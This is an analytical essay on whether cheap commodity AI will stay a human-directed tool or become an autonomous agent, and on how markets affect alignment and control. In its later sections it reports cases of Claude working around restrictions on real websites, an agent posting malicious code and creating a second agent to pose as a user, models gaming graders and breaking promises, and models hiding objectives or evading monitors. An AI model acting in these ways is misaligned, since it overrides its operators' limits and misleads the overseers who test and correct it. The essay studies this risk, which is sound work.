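Karnofsky's answer to another objection shows how a tool can gradually become an agent. Some critics argued that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could propose what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Dropping review in this way is sensible engineering, but anyone who does it for every step ends up with an agent. He also accepted that some programmers might release an agent to gain power over their rivals, and thought the remedy was security measures. His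 argument is therefore much stronger evidence that people can keep AI a tool than that they will.

### Many services, with agents among them

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Developing AI consists of tasks such as designing a network, training it and testing the result. As AI takes over these tasks, it becomes a service for building more services. The whole collection could eventually do everything a general agent could, so customers would have little reason to want one.

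Drexler used translation to show how capable a service could be. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, yet it would still receive one text and return another. If developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use all its computation for translating, because any other use would be wasteful.

Not all of Drexler's services are tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they include self-driving cars and other agents with limited tasks. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he said that agents "are not central, they are products". He saw no need for a single general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. Such an agent would need the same abilities as the services, but combined in one system that is harder to test. A company that builds separate services can limit what each one knows, control what it remembers and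 use independent systems to check its work.

In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler calls the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In the full report, he expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warns that a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent, or that someone might build an agent simply to make as much money as possible.

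Drexler worried less that competition would force people to hand control to AI. Tactical decisions, such as how to block a cyberattack, may need to happen at machine speed, but people could still choose their overall strategy at their own pace, with AI advice. To keep the advice honest, developers could train systems to predict the results of each option, without rewarding them when a client accepts a recommendation. However, he conceded that competition might still favour systems with appealing messages.

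Seven years later, Drexler's forecast looks about half right. As he expected, AI companies have automated much of their own research step by step, within an ordinary development process. But they have done so largely with general-purpose models running as agents. A user can give such a model a new goal by changing its instructions, which is impossible with a system that only translates. Drexler makes a good case that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from limited services, but he also says they may go on to build less limited systems.

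### What a buyer saves by removing the person

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that buyers will prefer agents to tools. His example is Google Maps, whose users want to reach their destination "without doing any driving" rather than to have excellent directions for their own sake.

Suppose an insurance company pays its staff $60 an hour, and an employee working alone takes an hour to handle a claim. With a tool, the employee directs each step and finishes in 20 minutes. With an agent, the employee spends only 3 minutes checking the result, but the agent uses three times as many tokens as the tool.

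| Cost per claim | Employee alone | Employee with a tool | Agent with a final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's time | $60 | $20 | $3 |
| Tokens | $0 | $2 | $6 |
| Total | $60 | $22 | $9 |
| Total if tokens become ten times cheaper | $60 | $20.20 | $3.60 |

Cheaper tokens barely reduce the cost of using the tool, because most of that cost is wages, but they reduce the cost of using the agent by 60 per cent. Step 1 of the reassuring argument therefore works against step 2. If competition makes AI a cheap commodity, the person directing it becomes by far the most expensive part of the job, so the company has more reason to do without them.

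How suppliers charge could add to this pressure. OpenAI, for example, wants to sell completed work instead of tokens, which is hard to do if its system stops after every step to wait for instructions. Agents already account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter. They use many tokens per job, so this overstates their share of the work, but it is still hard to reconcile with a market that prefers tools.

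Taking people out of decisions can save time as well as wages. Gwern points out that if a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Trading firms therefore keep few people involved, which makes it harder to step in when a program goes wrong. Human supervisors can even make results worse. In contests where people and chess programs played as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

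The insurance example leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the agent made one more mistake per 100 claims than an employee with a tool, it would still be cheaper at the original token price as long as each mistake cost the company less than $1,300. The company might therefore leave small claims to the agent and have an employee with a tool handle the large ones. But it would count only the losses it had to pay. If the agent wrongly rejected a claim and the customer gave up, the mistake might save the company money.

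Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning and reasoning involve many choices. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand results to get within about a degree. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 degrees and keep halving the remaining range, which takes ten tests. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo benefited in a similar way. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained.

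Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance. An agent that has learned when not to act can limit itself to giving answers, so it will do as well as the tool where action is useless and may do better where action helps. The proof does not cover whether the agent is equally safe.

Many of the choices on Gwern's list are also harmless, such as which part of an image to examine or which example to study next. A program can make them without access to anyone's bank account. Karnofsky had already suggested giving a tool a fixed set of safe ways to collect data, and Drexler's services could run experiments inside a closed laboratory. Gwern's point about intelligence is therefore a strong objection to AI that makes no choices, but a much weaker one to AI that acts within firm limits. The economic argument is harder to answer because it applies to the actions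 customers want to pay for.

### Capable AI with limited power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will act in the world and ask how people can stay in charge of it. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they think its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

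Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. An AI accountant might understand a company's finances better than anyone, but it can't steal money if it can only read the books. People who fear superintelligence often assume that highly capable AI will become powerful, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that much power.

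They also think people who use AI will remain a match for AI acting alone. They accept that this is no longer true in chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the program, but they expect few important tasks to be like that. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they can be tested. The one about forecasting would be wrong if an AI gained a clear and lasting lead over the best human forecasters, but not if it only matched them.

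#### Why they expect adoption to be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to change how they work. The invention can be sudden, but the later stages usually take decades. Electric power hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station, because factories had to rearrange their buildings and their work to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, though use has grown a great deal since then.

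Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which couldn't help warn doctors about cases they hadn't noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between capability and reliability in AI agents. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they later helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. The difference matters to buyers because an agent that always fails at the same tenth of its tasks is much easier to supervise than one that fails unpredictably.

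Slow adoption gives societies time to adapt, but it doesn't mean that AI will remain a tool. A hospital that waits until 2035 to adopt AI may skip tools and start with agents. Average adoption rates also don't show how far the fastest adopters have gone. Anthropic, for example, already relies on Claude to write most of its code.

#### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They think this would waste most of the benefit of automation, so people would either approve everything without looking or lose business to less careful competitors. Gwern would agree. But there are many other ways to control a system, most of them from older branches of engineering. Operators can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible and set automatic cut-offs. They can also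 use simpler, more reliable AI systems to watch over more capable ones.

A company could use an agent to pay its bills. It could let the agent read every invoice but pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $500 at a time. The bank could hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it, and block the account if the agent spends over $5,000 in an hour. These limits don't depend on the agent having good intentions, but they do require the company to anticipate what could go wrong and to make sure that the agent can't add suppliers to the approved list or raise its own limits.

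This argument differs from the claim that AI is safe because it is a limited tool. The bill-paying agent chooses its own actions, and the safety comes from the limits people put around it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the risk might be manageable even if step 2 of the reassuring argument is false.

They expect companies to set such limits mainly out of self-interest, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable. They acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which makes its work harder to understand and control, but they expect the added risk to deter them. They cite self-driving cars as a case where safety helped commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its cautious rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

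But regulators took away Cruise's licence, so the example is better evidence for a regulated market than for market forces alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often neglected safety when the harm fell on others, as in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and they want regulation to correct this. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. Their prediction that people will stay in control by default therefore applies to civilian uses where mistakes hurt the company's own business or a regulator penalises it for them.

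#### Objections and the position in late 2026

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that work on alignment and governance is urgent. The first point may well be right, but it doesn't tell us whether Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

A more serious problem is their view that the risks of AI come mainly from its use rather than its development. They conclude that faster progress in the laboratory has little direct bearing on how AI affects society. But when a company uses agents to do its research, development is itself a potentially risky use of AI. The agents may be working with the company's code, its chips and the next generation of models. The company also has a strong commercial reason to let them work quickly, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

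In more recent work, Narayanan and Kapoor take this possibility seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation that will measure, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects on society, and they treat alignment as only one of many defences against AI's risks.

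They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents carry out research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. This is good evidence that the agents they tested couldn't replace a researcher, but weaker evidence about how much agents can speed up research that people still direct.

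Kapoor and colleagues believe people can manage advanced AI, but only if they do a lot of work they haven't done yet. They say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Their position is therefore more cautious than a forecast that AI will stay under control by default.

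## How capable and independent are the models now on sale?

The argument that commodity AI will be safe depends on the models on sale being limited. A model could be limited because it lacks skill or because it needs a person to direct it, and it can have one limit without the other. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant but does nothing until someone presses the keys. A robot vacuum cleaner has very little skill but works for an hour on its own.

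### Mathematics as a test of skill

Open problems in mathematics, which no expert has solved, are a hard test of skill. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's own checking program had accepted all 175,187 files. A second, separately written program checked everything the main theorems depend on and also found no errors.

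Alpöge guided much of the work. In his account, reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and led Claude to a similar situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The main advances took about six weeks. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, so he relied on Lean to confirm it.

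In August, an Anthropic employee had simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed but improved a longstanding partial result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference in the autumn, or he may have had a better model. Either way, customers couldn't have bought the same help, because he used internal Claude models.

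OpenAI relied more on scale. In September it published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That is about a century of work for one agent.

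There is a dispute over how much the agents relied on human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) also stresses the human research that came before. OpenAI ran the agents itself, and few customers could pay for an effort on that scale.

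A month later, OpenAI needed far less computing power and far less human help. On 6 October it released 372 results on open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math*, by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, that 63 per cent of the 372 results were full solutions, and that each result took roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model therefore completely solved about one problem in 17. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a full solution costs roughly $1,700 to $17,000, less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

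AI has recently helped resolve many open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI and others from people with heavy AI assistance, so the count is better evidence of what people and AI can do together than of what AI can do alone. It also includes work with unreleased models.

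At least one famous result came from a model on public sale. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an idea about when certain systems of equations can be reversed. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that people can check the counterexample very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

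Even if language models only recombine widely shared knowledge, as Rao argues, that was evidently enough to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations. The premise that models will stay weak is also a forecast, and recent forecasts of this kind have been poor. Mowshowitz reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before Alpöge announced one. Hardly anyone expected one in 2026, although many Metaculus users don't keep their predictions up to date.

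### How long agents can work alone

A model that can prove a theorem from one prompt needs little direction for that job, but proving a theorem is an unusually well-defined goal. METR measures independence more broadly by giving agents software tasks of different lengths, based on how long a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent may finish much sooner than the expert would.

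The usual way to estimate the horizon is to fit a curve like this one:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Most employers want better odds than that. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the curve gives these limits:

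| Success rate the user needs | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of twelve hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. But METR had few long tasks to test with, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that guess already seemed much too low.

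METR has since had to find harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress remains exponential on at least some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which puts the original trend at one doubling every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have become about 68 hours by December, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. Starting from the two ends of the confidence interval gives 30 and 370 hours, so this is only a rough guide.

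Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for a model. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the early trend, but the recent gains are no less impressive, because they came in the harder range.

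METR's tests of individual models also suggest that agents can work alone for a long time when the goal is clear. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) had tested its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release. METR judged the new model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

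### Work without an answer key

Most jobs don't come with a test that the finished work must pass. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but no model met the standard for an employee. None did in November 2026 either, when Hong tested the newest models as well for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

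A report that meets two-thirds of its requirements can still save time if the gaps are obvious. Otherwise, somebody has to check everything, and an agent that needs that much supervision is being used as a tool. In this respect, the tool view describes much office work in late 2026 quite well.

Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these results didn't surprise him, and that researchers need to do much more work of this kind to get a fuller picture.

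This weakness comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can instantly check a proof or a program, but not a research plan whose value may take a year to become clear. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let them learn from millions of crashes. They add that much of what an organisation knows is never written down, so a model can't read it.

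This gap offers limited protection. People can supply the judgement and leave the checkable work to agents. Working this way has let Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate. Some dangerous tasks are also easy to check. An attempt to break into a computer, for example, either works or doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

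### When a model goes beyond its instructions

An agent can also cause trouble without being especially skilled. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

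A model can behave this way without having a hostile goal. If training rewards it for finishing tasks, it may treat a restriction as another obstacle to finishing. Models below the frontier can do this too. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* that one case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model that Anthropic has sold since 2025.

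The incidents happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, and we can't tell from a list of them how rare they are among all the jobs Claude completed. But they show that selling a product by the meter doesn't ensure that it will do only what its buyer asks. Customers pay by the token whether Claude respects a restriction or gets around it.

### A prediction about forecasting

Results from 2026 provide an early test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They argued that such events involve a lot of "irreducible error", meaning chance that nobody can predict, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

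Suppose all the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21, only 0.01 better than someone who says 60 per cent. A cleverer forecaster could do much better only by finding evidence that others had missed.

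In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). The result shows that the best systems can beat strong human competitors, but luck matters in a single contest, and the winners didn't have to beat a team of professionals working together.

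Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, describes a closer test. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

The prediction has narrowly held. A tie isn't a meaningful lead for AI, and a fair test would count only the geopolitical questions. If people are close to the limit, the bots should catch up quickly and then stop improving, which seems to have happened between the spring and the summer. But two seasons are too few to distinguish a limit from a brief pause.

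Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that does little to support the reassuring argument. A bot that matches ten professionals is still a capable product, and a limit on how well AI can predict elections wouldn't limit what it can do in fields where chance matters less, such as programming.

### How much of the premise survives

The leading models remain uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds important areas where it falls well behind. Its failures are no longer mainly simple mistakes or invented facts, so they're harder to describe than before, and it's harder for a buyer to know when to check the work.

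Differences between the leading models are smaller. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capability index and 164 on the software version, where it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The best score on the main index rises by 14 points a year, so three points is about two and a half months of progress if software scores rise at a similar pace.

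What people buy is the best evidence for the tool view. Demirer and colleagues found that models well below the best handled nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Most translation and form-filling will probably go to cheap models with narrow jobs, much as the utility comparison suggests.

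But a catastrophe would depend on the most dangerous uses of AI, even if they were rare. If one token in a thousand went to an agent attacking a power grid, the harmless 999 wouldn't weaken the attack. Cheap models are also improving. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, a capability that only the best model offers this year will cost between a tenth and a fifth as much next year.

The premise therefore holds for much of the market but not for the best models. Most customers buy modest models for simple jobs, and even the strongest models still need people for work that depends on judgement. The first reflects demand and the second reflects the current state of training, and neither permanently limits what suppliers can sell. When the goal is clear and a computer can check the result, models on sale already work for hours without help, and at least one has solved a problem that specialists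 couldn't.

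## Would AI be easier to align if it were a commodity?

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights, and twenty hosting companies start selling access to the model the next day. The model is now much more of a commodity, but it is no better aligned, because its weights haven't changed. Competition can affect alignment only by changing what developers and their customers do.

How hard a model is to align depends on how capable it is, how much it does unsupervised and how its developer trained it. The money, time and talent that developers put into aligning it depend on what they gain or lose by doing so. A market that doubled this effort could still end up with worse-aligned models if the difficulty grew faster.

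### What makes alignment difficult

The first large language models learned mostly by imitating human text. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that this gave them roughly human-like goals, whereas older theories predicted that capable AI would pursue alien ones. Developers have since added a stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. This is similar to how AlphaZero learned chess, and the essay warns that it may make models less human-like.

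In the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, the speaker accepts that agents trained this way are much more capable and therefore much harder to align, but thinks this amplifies familiar problems rather than creating fundamentally different ones. If so, what researchers learn from today's models should still help with stronger ones.

The market affects the technical difficulty of alignment only indirectly, through the kinds of AI that customers pay for. If customers wanted only tools that translate text or read forms, developers would have less reason to build agents, which are harder to align. But cheap tokens make it more profitable to replace a tool and its human operator with an agent, so commodity prices probably make alignment harder.

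### How customers could make AI safer

A commodity market could still increase the effort developers put into alignment. If customers can switch easily, they will leave a supplier whose model lies to them or deletes their files, so developers have to fix such faults to keep their revenue. A company may put up with bad behaviour from a model it cannot replace, but it can turn off a suspect model the same day if equivalent ones are available. A government could also order a dangerous model off the market, because the hospitals and banks that used it could switch to another.

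Customers can check work more easily when they buy it in small, well-defined pieces. An accountant can compare a model's total with the receipts, but would struggle to review a month of an agent's decisions. When customers can't check the work themselves, they can have a rival company's model check it, so they don't have to trust a single developer.

Wide use also exposes faults that tests miss. If a model does something alarming once in a million conversations, a developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A billion conversations with customers would produce about a thousand examples. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* makes a similar point about reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task as intended. Researchers can study many real cases of it, which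 should make progress easier than in other areas of alignment.

This argument is strong for faults that customers notice, because they can leave a supplier over them. That gives small customers some power over very large companies, and it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. But customers can't leave over a fault they don't know about. Giving a model a bounded job also doesn't limit what the model can do, because a developer may sell the same general-purpose model to a translator and to someone running agents overnight.

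### Faults that customers can't see

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden faults can ruin a market. Suppose half of all used cars are sound and half are lemons, which soon break down. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a sound car and $4,000 for a lemon, but they can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $7,000. The owners of sound cars want at least $8,000, so they don't sell. That leaves only lemons, and once buyers realise this, they won't pay more than $4,000.

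The market for AI could be worse than the market for used cars, because a faulty model may look better than a sound one. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 jobs. The first reports its 20 failures, and the second disguises its failures as successes. The customer sees success rates of 80 and 100 per cent and will probably buy the second agent. If the customer discovers most of the false successes within a month, as might happen with broken software, they will switch to the first. If the failures take years to discover, or harm someone other than the customer, the honest agent's developer may go out of business before customers switch.

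Paul Christiano thinks training encourages this kind of behaviour. He helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He and the lectures' host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

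Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the British AI Security Institute tested earlier in the year. To complete its assignment, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is one expert's judgement, but there is experimental evidence for the process he worries about.

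#### An experiment on pleasing the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automatic grader rewards one programming style and that OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

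If a model tries to please the grader, its two copies will write different programs. For example, if the first copy uses a style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second, which believes the grader dislikes that style, uses it in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues found that this gap tended to grow during training. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gaps stayed small.

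In one honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In another case, a version from late in training was asked for a random odd number and also saw a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

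These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the finished product may have behaved better. But a model that optimises for good grades will also do well on alignment tests, so customers may not learn much from a good score. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* notes that visible misbehaviour is becoming less common in frontier models, which could mean that they are better aligned or just better at getting high grades. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

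Penalising a model for the faults that testers catch can make its other faults harder to find. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that if developers penalise a model whenever an automatic monitor detects cheating, it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Customer complaints could have the same effect if developers train models to avoid whatever customers complain about, because the faults that remain will be the ones customers don't notice.

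#### When the seller doesn't know either

In Akerlof's market, sellers know which cars are lemons, and the owner of a sound car can prove it by offering a guarantee. AI developers may not know whether their models are sound. In October, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even if a developer in that position offers refunds, it can't honestly promise that its model is safe.

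#### When customers like the fault

Users like some of the faults in AI models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

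OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, which it trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One update made the model so flattering that the company had to withdraw the update. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, treats this as one of several warnings. The withdrawal supports the claim that wide use exposes faults quickly, but customers' ratings had also helped cause this fault.

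El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. They had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on whatever the audiences preferred. In most cases, harmful content became more common. One model's rate of misrepresenting the product in sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent after training, and real people preferred its new pitches 56 per cent of the time. The other model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. These rates are mostly low, and the first model's rate of disinformation on social media fell. The experiment shows that competing for approval can make a model less honest, but not that it always does.

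### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Asking a rival's model to check an answer works only if the two models tend to make different errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of questions, so the second model will expose nine in ten of the first one's errors, but it will expose none if they always fail together.

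*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often they picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
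| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. More worryingly, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company. The researchers also found correlated errors in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well 60 job applicants suited 30 jobs. When a model graded a less accurate one, it gave too high a mark because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself.

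Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would be right together or wrong together on 82 per cent of questions by chance. The measure that they built on is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

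If the two models actually match on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

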